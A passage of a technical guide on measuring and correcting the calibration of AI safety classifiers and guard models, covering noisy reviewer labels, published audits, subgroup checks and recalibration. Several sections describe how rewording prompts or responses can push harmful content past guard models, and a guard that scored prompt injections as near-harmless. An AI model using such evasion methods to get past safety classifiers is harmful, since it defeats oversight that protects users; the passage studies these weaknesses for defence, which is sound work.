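Two reviewers are enough if the auditor also uses the classifier's scores, an idea that goes back to Hui and Walter (1980). The auditor divides the items into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group and counts how many in each group the first reviewer flagged, how many the second flagged and how many both flagged. Suppose two reviewers with a = 2% and b = 85% label the worked sample independently. Each would flag about 58 of the 900 items scored 0.30 or lower and 52 of the 100 scored higher. Both would flag about 35 of the items in the low group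 and 44 in the high one. These six counts determine the six unknowns: a and b for each reviewer and the true rate in each group (5.4% and 60%).

The classifier doesn't need to be calibrated for this, but the two groups must have clearly different true rates. The auditor must also assume that reviewers are more likely to flag violating items than harmless ones, because swapping the two classes would give the same counts. Both methods also require that reviewers make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed.

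### Hanada and Futami's tests

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) combines these estimates with ECE. The auditor calculates U for each reviewer's label, averages the results for each item and subtracts the item's score. The auditor then takes the mean difference in each bin and adds up the absolute values of these means, weighting each by its bin's share of items.

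More reliable reviewers can count for more. The best weight for a reviewer is proportional to

(b − a)² / [(1 − μ)a(1 − a) + μ b(1 − b)]

where μ is the base rate. If one reviewer has a = 2% and b = 85%, and another has a = 10% and b = 70%, the first gets 86% of the weight in the worked sample.

The estimate relies on a and b being the same at every score. Reviewers' mistakes also need to be independent if the auditor has to infer a and b from repeated labels, but not if both are known. Hanada and Futami also bound how much a wrong a or b can distort the result. With one reviewer and an estimated gap b − a of 0.83, errors of up to 2 percentage points in each rate can change ECE by at most 0.024, not counting the effects of chance or binning. That is almost as large as the worked sample's corrected ECE of 0.026.

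Their first test used artificial data with three simulated annotators, whose false-positive rates were 8%, 13% and 18% and whose miss rates were 16%, 11% and 6%. With 8,000 items and estimated error rates, the method's estimates were off from the true ECE by about 0.004 on average for two miscalibrated classifiers (true ECE 0.090 and 0.083). For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it gave about 0.013 instead of zero, because random variation still inflates ECE. Majority voting did nearly as well for one of the miscalibrated classifiers, because two annotators rarely mislabeled the same item.

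The next test used four public datasets on income, credit default, mortgages and medical care. Hanada and Futami trained six kinds of classifier on the original labels, then simulated two to four annotators with error rates between 2% and 30%. They recalibrated each classifier using either the average of the raw annotations or the corrected labels, and measured ECE against the original labels of separate test items. The table gives the results in percent.

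| Recalibration | Income | Credit default | Mortgages | Medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.58 | 8.43 | 6.44 | 10.65 |
| Temperature scaling, raw | 12.22 | 12.50 | 15.33 | 19.12 |
| Temperature scaling, corrected | 3.00 | 5.54 | 4.44 | 12.09 |
| Logistic curve, raw | 12.31 | 10.09 | 14.01 | 11.76 |
| Logistic curve, corrected | 2.35 | 2.37 | 1.96 | 3.37 |
| Average in each bin, raw | 9.17 | 9.06 | 11.39 | 10.56 |
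| Average in each bin, corrected | 0.80 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 2.39 |

Recalibrating to the raw annotations made the true calibration worse in 11 of 12 cases. If annotators wrongly flag 20% of harmless items, recalibration raises the predicted risk of even the safest items to at least 20%. Correcting the labels helped in every case except temperature scaling on the medical data, probably because adjusting a single temperature couldn't fix the error. These results are good, but the simulated annotators' mistakes were guaranteed to fit the correction's assumptions.

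The third test used real labelling mistakes from CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs, each labelled by three people. Hanada and Futami reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle" and used probabilities from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They treated the dataset's original labels as correct and did not use them in the fitting.

| Recalibration by bins | ECE against original labels | ECE against raw annotations | Corrected ECE |
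|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 2.83% | 2.44% |
| Using raw annotations | 4.35% | 0.45% | 4.70% |
| Using corrected labels | 0.47% | 4.29% | 0.48% |

A team that checked only against the raw annotations would think the first recalibration removed most of the error, when it actually doubled the error. The corrected ECE gives the right order without using the original labels. Hanada and Futami call this a stress test because real annotators may not err independently or at the same rate for every score. The test is still easier than most safety policies, since few photographs are on the border between an animal and a vehicle.

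### Two other corrections

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, corrects the confidence version of ECE. The measure, called Noisy-adaECE, puts equal numbers of items in each bin. With two classes and a share ε of wrong labels, it estimates the true accuracy in each bin as

(observed accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

This is the same formula as before with a = ε and b = 1 − ε, so it assumes reviewers are equally likely to err on violating and harmless items. In the worked sample, about 3.4% of all labels would be wrong. Using this figure for both kinds of mistake would raise the rate at 0.90 from 70% to 71%, well short of 82%. Penso also gives a general version with a separate error rate for each class, which suits safety labels better.

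Penso tested the method on medical images after making 20% of the validation labels wrong. On one set of skin images, ordinary temperature scaling raised the calibration error of a ResNet-50 classifier from 3.5% to 18.8%. The wrong labels made the classifier seem less accurate than it was, so the scaling lowered its confidence too much. Temperature scaling based on Noisy-adaECE lowered the error to 3.0%, and scaling with clean labels lowered it to 2.0%.

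Those results relied on knowing the noise level. When Penso estimated it during training, the method failed on a set of chest X-rays in which more than 60% of images showed no disease. With 5% of labels wrong, the error was 12.8% after the correction, compared with 5.9% after ordinary temperature scaling. Penso attributes this to the difficulty of estimating label errors when one class is much more common. The same problem could be serious in safety audits, where harmless items may make up 99% of traffic.

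*LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) weights each label between 0.05 and 1 instead of estimating error rates. Labels to which the classifier assigns a low probability get lower weights. The method then corrects the classifier's scores using isotonic regression on the weighted labels. A second version, Gated-LWCal, moves the corrected scores back towards the originals if too many labels contradict the classifier.

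Across 432 tests with noisy labels, the average ECE was 0.188 for the original classifiers, 0.147 after ordinary isotonic regression and 0.113 after LWCal. Clean labels would have given 0.057. LWCal worked well when 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, but at 40% it raised ECE from 0.185 to 0.198. When annotators mainly missed positive cases, LWCal also raised cross-entropy from 0.428 to 0.450, while Gated-LWCal lowered it to 0.410.

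This approach has a basic flaw for an audit because it gives the least weight to labels that contradict the classifier, which are the ones that would reveal its mistakes. In the worked sample, each of the 18 flagged items with a score of 0.02 would count a tenth as much as a harmless item with the same score. The estimated rate at that score would be 0.3%, a quarter of the corrected 1.2%. LWCal may be useful for recalibrating a classifier that a team already trusts, but it can't provide independent evidence that the trust is justified.

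### When error rates vary

The corrections above use the same a and b for every score. But reviewers probably err more on borderline items, which often have middling scores. Suppose that for items scored 0.60 they wrongly flag 8% of harmless items and catch only 70% of violating ones. The corrected rate at that score is then 52% instead of 46%, so an operator who considers blocking a harmless item as bad as allowing a violating one should block these items. Violations among the items scored 0.90 may be easier to spot. If reviewers catch 95% of them, the corrected rate there is 73% instead of 82%.

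An auditor can measure a and b separately for low, middle and high scores, though this takes more gold items. Repeated labels also allow a partial check of the assumptions. With two reviewers and the worked sample's five scores, the auditor observes 15 rates and estimates only nine unknowns. If no single pair of error rates for each reviewer fits all 15 reasonably well, the assumptions are wrong. Reviewers' error rates may rise with the score if they can see it, which is another reason to hide the scores.

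Shared blind spots are harder to detect. Suppose that 10% of violating items use coded language that no reviewer understands, so reviewers flag them no more often than harmless items. If reviewers catch 94% of the other violations, they catch 85% of all violations. But methods based on agreement between reviewers will treat the coded items as harmless and estimate a detection rate of 94%, no matter how many labels are collected. The corrected rate at 0.90 will then be 74% instead of 82%. If coded items are equally common among the violations at every score, the check with 15 rates will not reveal the problem either.

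Pinterest's figures suggest that such overlap is common. If three reviewers each missed 8.2% of violations independently, their majority vote would miss only 1.9%, an improvement of 6.3 points. On the policy where a single reviewer missed at least 8.2%, the actual improvement was 2.8 points. Gold labels from experts can reveal mistakes that reviewers share, if the experts don't make them too.

Language models used as labellers, often called LLM judges, raise the same concerns. In Pinterest's tests, some individual models missed many more violations than a single human reviewer, while others missed fewer. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures in AI agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flags no failures, the true rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down. The paper also warns that a detection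 rate for whole patterns of failure can't correct a rate measured for single turns of a conversation. Safety audits that label both messages and conversations face the same problem.

The worst case is a judge that resembles the classifier, for example because developers trained both on similar data. Such a judge tends to miss the violations that the classifier scores too low. If it catches only 40% of violations among items scored 0.02, an observed rate of 3% implies a true rate of 2.6%, so the classifier understates the risk. An auditor who assumed the usual 85% would get 1.2% and conclude that the classifier overstates it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a judge's error rates for another model assumes that the judge treats both models' outputs alike, which an auditor should check with new human labels.

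Auditors can also combine a few human labels with many from a judge without estimating a and b. The simplest version takes the violation rate among the human-labelled items and adds the judge's flag rate on all items minus its flag rate on the human-labelled ones. Suppose reviewers find violations in 11% of a random sample, and the judge flags 13% of that sample and 14% of all items. The estimate is then 11% + (14% − 13%) = 12%. This corrects for differences between the judge and the reviewers, but not for the reviewers' own mistakes.

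### Reporting a range

The error rates are usually uncertain, so a single corrected figure looks more exact than it is. The auditor can instead report the corrected rates for all plausible values of a and b. For the worked sample, plausible values might be 1% to 3% for a and 75% to 95% for b.

| Risk probability | Observed rate | Lowest corrected rate | Highest corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 0% | 2.7% |
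| 0.10 | 10% | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| 0.30 | 20% | 18.5% | 25.7% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 40.2% | 52.7% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 72.8% | 93.2% |

Throughout this range, the classifier overstates the risk of items scored 0.30 and 0.60. At the other three scores, it could be overstating or understating the risk. The range is also too wide to determine whether an operator with a threshold of 0.50 should block the items scored 0.60.

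These figures leave out sampling error. When separate gold items supply a and b, Dobi and colleagues' formula for the corrected rate's variance includes both sources:

[Var(r) + m² Var(b) + (1 − m)² Var(a)] / (b − a)²

Suppose the auditor estimated b from 100 violating gold items and a from 300 harmless ones. At a score of 0.90, the 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from about 63% to 100%, and nearly all of its width comes from having only 40 labels at that score. At 0.02, uncertainty about a contributes more to the width than sampling does. Collecting more labels is therefore the most effective way to narrow the interval at high scores, but at low scores the auditor also needs more harmless gold items.

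Very rare harms require an impractical number of gold items. With a true rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, even 100,000 harmless gold items would leave an interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.17% for the true rate. Having experts check every flag takes much less work.

The auditor can also get the interval by simulation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a language model that judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new error rates from the range their 164 test pairs allowed, and reapplied the correction. A safety auditor could resample conversations in the same way. The simulation still assumes the error rates are the same for all items, so the auditor should repeat it with different rates for low, middle and high scores.

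## What audits of guard models have found, overall and by group

In the first broad audit of guard models, Liu and colleagues tested nine open models on twelve public datasets and found all nine poorly calibrated. The average ECE, in its confidence version, ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the original Llama Guard) on prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark) on responses. The models were usually overconfident. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with confidence above 90% but were right less often than that.

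Results for the same model differed greatly between datasets. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on a set of prompts published by OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench's prompts. The HarmBench prompts are all harmful requests, so Llama Guard probably classified most of them as safe with high confidence.

Calibration was also worse on jailbreak prompts. WildGuard's ECE there was 34.9%, even though it classified the prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%. If both figures are right, most of the calibration error came from underconfidence, meaning that verdicts were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. An F1 score that high means that at most about 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Underconfidence must therefore account for at least 21 of the 35 points.

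Liu and colleagues also compared guard models' calibration on responses from ten language models. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 but 49.4% on responses from Solar. They suggest that guard models trained on one model's responses do worse on unfamiliar ones, but the evidence is mixed. Llama Guard 3 did worse on responses from Llama 2 than on those from Qwen, and WildGuard's ECE still varied from 9.2% to 37.3%, although it was trained on responses from a wider range of models. Some of the variation is also due to chance, because splitting one dataset ten ways leaves small groups.

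### Sensitivity to wording and context

Some guard models classify the prompt when they should be classifying the response. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard a blank response to classify. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after harmless prompts but 16% to 29% after harmful ones. *Safety Reconstructed* describes a similar test with 250 safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but less than one point for NemoGuard, which has separate instructions for classifying responses. An auditor should therefore check refusals of harmful requests separately.

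Rewording a response can also change its risk score. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a language model reword responses without changing their meaning, then scored every version with six guard models. In their opening example, the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a risk probability of 0.02, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.59. Of the responses that a guard model had scored at 0.75 or higher, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that the same model classified as safe. Rewording almost never changed the verdict on responses scored at 0.25 or lower. The same small language model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some may have changed the meaning. When Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to score all versions of a response alike, ECE fell by up to 40%.

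### General-purpose models and dedicated guards

In Safety-Flag, published in July 2026, Hu tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. Among the five general-purpose models that he ranked, ECE ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. The four dedicated guards were better calibrated on average, with a mean ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

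A model with a low ECE could still be unsafe to use. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the ranked models but missed 54% of the harmful items. Two of the guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 34.5% and 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the items it missed were outside its policy.

The results look worse when measured by cross-entropy. On balanced data, a program that gives every item a risk probability of 0.50 has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. All six general-purpose models did worse, with values from 0.73 to 2.44. The worst was Qwen2.5-7B, although 80% of its verdicts were right. Its probabilities were so extreme that the penalty for its mistakes outweighed the benefit of its correct verdicts.

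The general-purpose models' written confidence scores had a lower ECE than their token probabilities in every case, but the written scores were less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to human reviewers would do better with the token probabilities.

Safety-Flag includes a "class-conditional ECE", calculated separately for harmful and benign items, which shows the direction of a model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B tended to let harmful items through, and its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones.

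They do not measure calibration, however, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier would not score zero. If such a classifier gives 100 items a risk probability of 0.60, 60 of them are violating, and it labels all 100 "violating" with a confidence of 0.60. Its accuracy is then 1 on the 60 violating items, which is 0.40 above its confidence, and 0 on the 40 harmless ones, which is 0.60 below. The same problem affects any test set that contains only harmful or only harmless items, including HarmBench's prompts.

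### When the measures disagree

*Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, introduces a guard model called LLaDA-Guard and compares it with 12 others on seven benchmarks. Here are six of the 13 models.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
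| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Llama Guard 4 ranks seventh of the 13 models by ECE and ninth by Brier score, but it has by far the worst cross-entropy. The next worst is 0.64. The likely cause is a small share of items that the model got wrong with near certainty. If 8% of items had a loss of 15 each, they would add 1.2 to the average, roughly the difference between Llama Guard 4 and models with similar Brier scores. A loss of 15 means giving the correct label a probability of about 3 in 10 million, though the size of such losses depends on how the researchers clipped the probabilities. A team that looked only at ECE or the Brier score would not have noticed the problem.

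The researchers were evaluating their own model, which came first on all three measures. But it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, and its average is the best because it did badly on few of them. One of the seven contains only harmless prompts, so ECE there mostly reflects false alarms.

Two of the guard models and five of the benchmarks also appear in the audit by Liu and colleagues. The table shows ECE in percent.

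| Benchmark | WildGuard, Liu and colleagues | WildGuard, *Safety Reconstructed* | Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 19.8 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.8 | 20.6 | 13.9 | 7.1 |
| XSTest | 5.0 | 3.3 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| BeaverTails | 23.2 | 12.7 | 32.3 | 26.6 |
| SafeRLHF | 23.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 7.4 |

Liu and colleagues report the higher ECE in all ten comparisons, often by a factor of about two and by more than three on SafeRLHF. *Safety Reconstructed* used only a selected sample of SafeRLHF, which may explain part of that difference. Differences in instructions, software settings or bins could also contribute. The gap is larger than most of the differences between guard models in either audit, so a new model's ECE is not comparable with a figure from another paper.

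A guard model can rank prompts well and still give badly calibrated probabilities. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on a dataset of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. Its AUROC was 0.968, so it ranked nearly every injection above nearly every harmless prompt. But its ECE was 0.474, and its Brier score was 0.464, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 0.50 every time. Half of the items were injections, so the model must have given most of them risk probabilities close to zero, only slightly higher than those of the harmless prompts. On a more familiar moderation benchmark, its ECE was 0.085.

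Two papers report fairly good calibration, each for its own system. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for an image and text guard that gives its verdict without reasoning first. A version that reasoned before answering put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, leaving almost no room to adjust a threshold. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes its probes on models' activations as reasonably well calibrated.

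### How pooling hides errors

In the worked sample, 20 of the 200 items scored 0.10 are violating, so the classifier looks calibrated at that score overall. But suppose half of these items fall under a privacy policy, with a true violation rate of 2%, and half under a harassment policy, with a rate of 18%. The classifier then overstates the risk by 8 percentage points for privacy and understates it by 8 for harassment. An operator who blocks items scored above 0.15 would let all of these harassment items through, although 18% of them are violating.

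Pooling can hide an error in this way but can't create one, because the true pooled ECE is never higher than the average ECE of the groups when the bins are the same. A bad pooled result is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a good one is only weak evidence that the classifier is well calibrated on any particular policy.

Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, found a large effect of this kind. They tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of writing a reply. The tests covered ten kinds of misbehaviour by language models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The items came from 44 existing benchmarks, 31 of which suited a standard yes-or-no question and had enough items of both classes.

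Jev's ECE was 0.047 with all 31 benchmarks pooled. The median ECE across individual benchmarks was 0.168, compared with the 0.074 that chance alone would produce in samples of that size. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, ECE was above the level that a perfectly calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time, whereas such a model would be expected to exceed it on only one or two.

Jev ranked items well, with a median AUROC of 0.886, so its main problem was matching base rates. Its average probability typically differed from a benchmark's actual share of misbehaviour by 12.5 percentage points. On tests of social bias, about 90% of items were positive, but Jev's average probability was 35%. In the pooled figure, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. Miscalibration made up roughly a quarter of Jev's typical Brier score, compared with 6% in the worked sample.

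Whether this is a flaw in Jev depends on how an operator uses it. A benchmark's base rate depends on which questions its designers chose and which model answered them, and a single item gives little information about either. But base rates also differ between policies, so an operator who applies one threshold to several policies has the same problem.

Some of the apparent error came from the labels, most of which were assigned by rules or language models. Guo and colleagues examined cases where Jev confidently disagreed with a label and found defects in three benchmarks. The labels in one sycophancy benchmark recorded whether the answer was wrong rather than whether the model had given in to the user. Under those labels, 123 of the 150 items were positive. When the researchers relabelled the items by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, 15 were positive, so no classifier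 could be calibrated to both sets of labels. In four other benchmarks, the label depended on information that Jev had not received.

Faulty labels do not explain all of Jev's calibration error. Its ECE was still above the chance level on six of eight benchmarks whose labels followed directly from a known answer or had been checked against human judgments. On one jailbreak benchmark with human labels, Jev agreed with people about as well as the benchmark's own language-model judge did (a kappa of 0.81 for both).

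### Choosing groups

A group is useful if the auditor can tell which items belong to it without knowing their labels and the operator can treat those items differently. Class-conditional ECE misleads because it groups items by label, which breaks the first condition. Grouping by the classifier's verdict is allowed because the operator knows the verdict when deciding what to do.

Policy area is usually the best grouping to start with. Policies differ in their base rates and in the losses from mistakes, so operators often set a separate threshold for each. The auditor should assign each item a policy area based on the item itself or the product it came from. If reviewers name a policy only when they flag an item, the harmless items will have no group.

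Language is another obvious way to group items, especially as Hu and Guo and colleagues tested only English. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish safety classifier, attributes the classifier's weak results on unfamiliar data to a shift in calibration. Reviewers' accuracy may also differ between languages. Suppose that reviewers wrongly flag 2% of harmless items in both languages but catch 85% of violations in one and 60% in the other. Among items that a perfectly calibrated classifier scores at 0.60, they would flag 52% in the first language and 37% in the second. An auditor could mistake this 15-point difference for a fault in the classifier.

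The base rate of violating prompts can differ by type of user, which changes the risk that a score implies. By the odds formula in the sampling discussion, a score with a likelihood ratio of 9 implies an 8% risk in a group where 1% of prompts are violating, and a 50% risk where 10% are. A classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish the two groups. Operators can often separate consumer accounts from business customers, or new accounts from established ones, and they should check whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

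It also helps to separate familiar items from unfamiliar ones. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper on guard models for several kinds of input, distinguishes tests with an unfamiliar policy from tests with a familiar format but a new type of harm or tool. A classifier may handle one kind of novelty much better than the other.

Combining all these categories leaves too few items in each group. Ten policies, eight languages, three types of user and four quarters make 960 groups, or about one item per group in the worked sample. It is more practical to check each category separately, then add a few combinations that someone has a specific reason to worry about. If a group is small but important, the auditor can review more of its items and weight them accordingly.

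### Small groups and many comparisons

Chance has a much larger effect on ECE in small groups. With the worked sample's scores, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of 0.014 on 1,000 items but about 0.045 on 100. The 100-item figure is higher than the 0.036 measured in the whole sample, so ranking groups by ECE would mostly make the smallest ones look worst.

For small groups, comparing the number of violations with the sum of the scores works better. A group of 100 items with the same mix of scores as the whole sample should have 13.4 violations on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The difference would be convincing only if reviewers found 8 or fewer violations, or 19 or more. This check is crude, but it catches the base-rate errors that affected Jev.

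The classifier in the worked sample overstates risk overall, so it probably overstates risk for most groups too. To find unusual groups, the auditor can replace each score with the violation rate observed at that score across the whole sample (0.40 instead of 0.60, for example), add up these rates for the group, and compare the total with the group's actual number of violations. By this method, a typical group of 100 should have 11 violations.

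Testing many groups produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the classifier is calibrated in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will be wrongly flagged. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a group is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The correction suits a formal claim that the classifier fails for a particular group, but it misses many real problems.

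The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more useful for deciding where to look next. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it selects. With 20 groups and a limit of 10%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with thresholds of 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The auditor then selects every group up to the last one whose p-value is no larger than its threshold. If the smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004, 0.013 and 0.030, and none of the later ones met their thresholds, this method would select three groups, while a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would select one.

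The largest measured gap between groups is also likely to be exaggerated, because chance probably contributed to its size. An auditor can correct for this by shrinking each gap towards the average gap, multiplying its distance from the average by V / (V + E²), where V is the variance of the true gaps between groups and E is the standard error of that group's gap. Suppose the average gap is zero, the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and one group has a measured gap of 8 points with a standard error of 3. The factor is 16 / (16 + 9) = 0.64, so the best estimate of that group's gap is about 5 points.

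### Attacks and changes over time

Attackers change their prompts in response to the classifier, which can worsen its calibration without changing the number of violations. Suppose attackers reword 14 of the 28 violating items scored 0.90 in the worked sample so that they score 0.02. The lowest-scoring group then has 32 violations among 614 items, or 5.2% instead of 3%. The highest-scoring group has 14 among 26, or 54% instead of 70%. ECE rises from 0.036 to 0.051.

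However, the scores now add up to about 122 instead of 134, which is closer to the 110 violations that reviewers find. A team that monitored only the total would conclude that the classifier had improved, so the team also needs to track the low scores separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 3% to 5.2%, it would have to review about 1,300 items with that score from before the change and another 1,300 from after it.

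Tests with known attacks are cheaper, but if every prompt is a violation, they measure how many violations the classifier misses, not whether its probabilities are right. Adding harmless prompts in the same style lets an auditor see whether the classifier reacts to the style or to the request. The share of violations in such a test is still arbitrary, so its results should not go into an average for ordinary traffic.

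Calibration can also change because the developer updates the classifier, the policy changes or people start talking about different things. Rescoring a fixed set of old items after every update helps separate these causes. If the old items' scores change, the classifier has changed, as happened with the Perspective service in May 2022. If those scores stay the same but new items with a given score violate the policy more often, either the traffic or the reviewers' standards have changed. Having reviewers relabel some of the old items, without seeing the first labels, shows whether their standards have changed.

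### From public benchmarks to live traffic

Public benchmarks are useful for comparing classifiers, but their results may be far from those in live traffic. Hu's estimates of cost are a good example. He combines the false-alarm rate and the miss rate into

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful content and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. When 1% of content is harmful and λ is 10, OLMo-2-7B is the cheapest of the models he compares, at about 0.15. But a program that never flags anything would cost only 0.01 × 10 = 0.10. Either these models are worse than useless at that base rate, or their false-alarm rates in ordinary traffic are much lower than on the benchmarks. The second explanation is plausible, because some of the benchmarks deliberately include benign items that look harmful. Only labels from live traffic can settle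 it.

Public items may also be in a classifier's training data. *Baszta* reports that 899 of the 900 items in one Polish benchmark were in its own training set, and it excludes that benchmark. Outsiders usually can't check this for a commercial model. Most benchmarks also lack the information needed to group items in ways that matter to an operator, such as by account type or date. Safety-Flag consists of single-turn items and gives no results by dialect or social group.

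Developers could fill these gaps with figures from their own traffic, but what they publish does not always help. For example, OpenAI's information sheet for its moderation model gives only ranking measures. A general claim that a model is calibrated isn't enough either, because calibration can vary between datasets. Jev's developer advertises calibrated probabilities, but Messoudi and Mansar measured an ECE of 0.034 on one moderation benchmark, 0.183 on another and 0.185 on prompt injections. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, which can also return probabilities for such decisions, had ECEs of 0.103, 0.297 and 0.262 on the same three tests.

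The most useful thing a developer could publish is a table for each policy and period showing how many items were reviewed in each score range, how many of those violated the policy, and how the developer selected the items. Outsiders could then calculate any of the usual measures without seeing users' content.

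## Recalibrating, moving the threshold or retraining

The right response to a bad audit result depends on which part is bad. Doubtful labels should be checked first, because recalibrating to wrong labels can make the probabilities worse. In the worked sample, reviewers' mistakes leave it unclear whether an operator with a threshold of 0.50 should block the items scored 0.60, so experts should recheck those 60 items before anyone changes the scores or the threshold.

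If the labels prove reliable and the miscalibration term is large, the team should remap the scores. A classifier tuned on data with a different base rate may need only a single shift. If the remaining uncertainty is large, the team needs a better classifier or more context, because no remapping can reduce that uncertainty. Sometimes the miscalibration affects no decision, and the team can leave it alone.

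### Four ways to remap the scores

Two of the four standard methods adjust the log-odds of the score, x = ln(s / (1 − s)), then use the sigmoid function σ to turn the result back into a probability. The last columns show each method's effect on the worked sample, where the original cross-entropy is 0.2756.

| Method | New score | Numbers to fit | 0.30 becomes | 0.60 becomes | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
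| Temperature scaling | σ(x / T) | 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.2735 |
| Platt scaling | σ(α + βx) | 2 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.2608 |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting curve that never falls as s rises | Depends on the data | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.2607 |
| Histogram binning | Observed violation rate in the item's bin | 1 per bin | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.2607 |

Temperature scaling comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found it the simplest method and often the most effective. The team chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled items. This helps if the classifier is overconfident in both verdicts, but it can't correct a bias towards one of them. In the worked sample, the sum of the scores rises from 134 to about 145, further from the 110 violations that reviewers found, even though the cross-entropy improves.

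Platt scaling adds an intercept, which corrects such a lean. Its best fit here is the line from the earlier calibration test, with α = −0.71 and β = 0.71. It fails when the errors don't follow a line in log-odds, and it can also make calibration worse. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a model trained on US census data for which Platt scaling raised one measure of calibration error from 0.035 to 0.383, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.013. Platt scaling on log-odds can leave the scores unchanged (with α = 0 and β = 1), so such a large increase was probably caused by how the method was fitted.

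If only the base rate has changed, β stays at 1 and the shift is

α = ln(π′ / (1 − π′)) − ln(π / (1 − π))

where π is the old base rate and π′ the new one. Going from a balanced benchmark to traffic with 1% violations gives α = −4.6, which turns a score of 0.90 into 8.3%, as in the earlier odds calculation. This prior correction needs no new labels if both base rates are known, but it depends on the earlier assumption of stable class densities.

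Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it overfits more easily than Platt scaling. For example, the corrected score of 0.70 for items originally scored 0.90 is based on 40 labels, so it has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Histogram binning has the same weakness. Estimating a 40% rate to within 5 points takes about 370 labels in that bin, so ten bins can require thousands of labels.

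Kumar and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by fitting a smooth curve first and then averaging its output within bins. For B bins and an error of ε, that number grows as B + 1/ε² instead of B/ε². With 20 bins and an error of 0.05, this is about 420 labels instead of 8,000, leaving out constant factors.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning can also produce scores of exactly 0. If none of the 200 lowest-scoring items used for fitting is violating, both methods may give similar items a score of 0, and a single later violation with that score makes the cross-entropy infinite. Adding half a violating item and half a harmless one to the group's counts raises the score to about 0.25%.

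Methods with one or two parameters need far fewer labels. Hu fitted temperatures on about 700 balanced items, and the temperatures varied by 5 to 13% between random splits. For Platt scaling, the worked sample's 1,000 labels gave a standard error of 0.06 for the slope. The number of violations in the sample matters most. The worked sample had 110, and a random sample of traffic with a 1% base rate would need 11,000 items to contain as many, so it is better to sample by score.

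Platt scaling is a good default for a safety classifier, and isotonic regression is an alternative when there are thousands of labels. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, includes these and newer variants in one open-source package.

### What happens to the ranking and the verdicts

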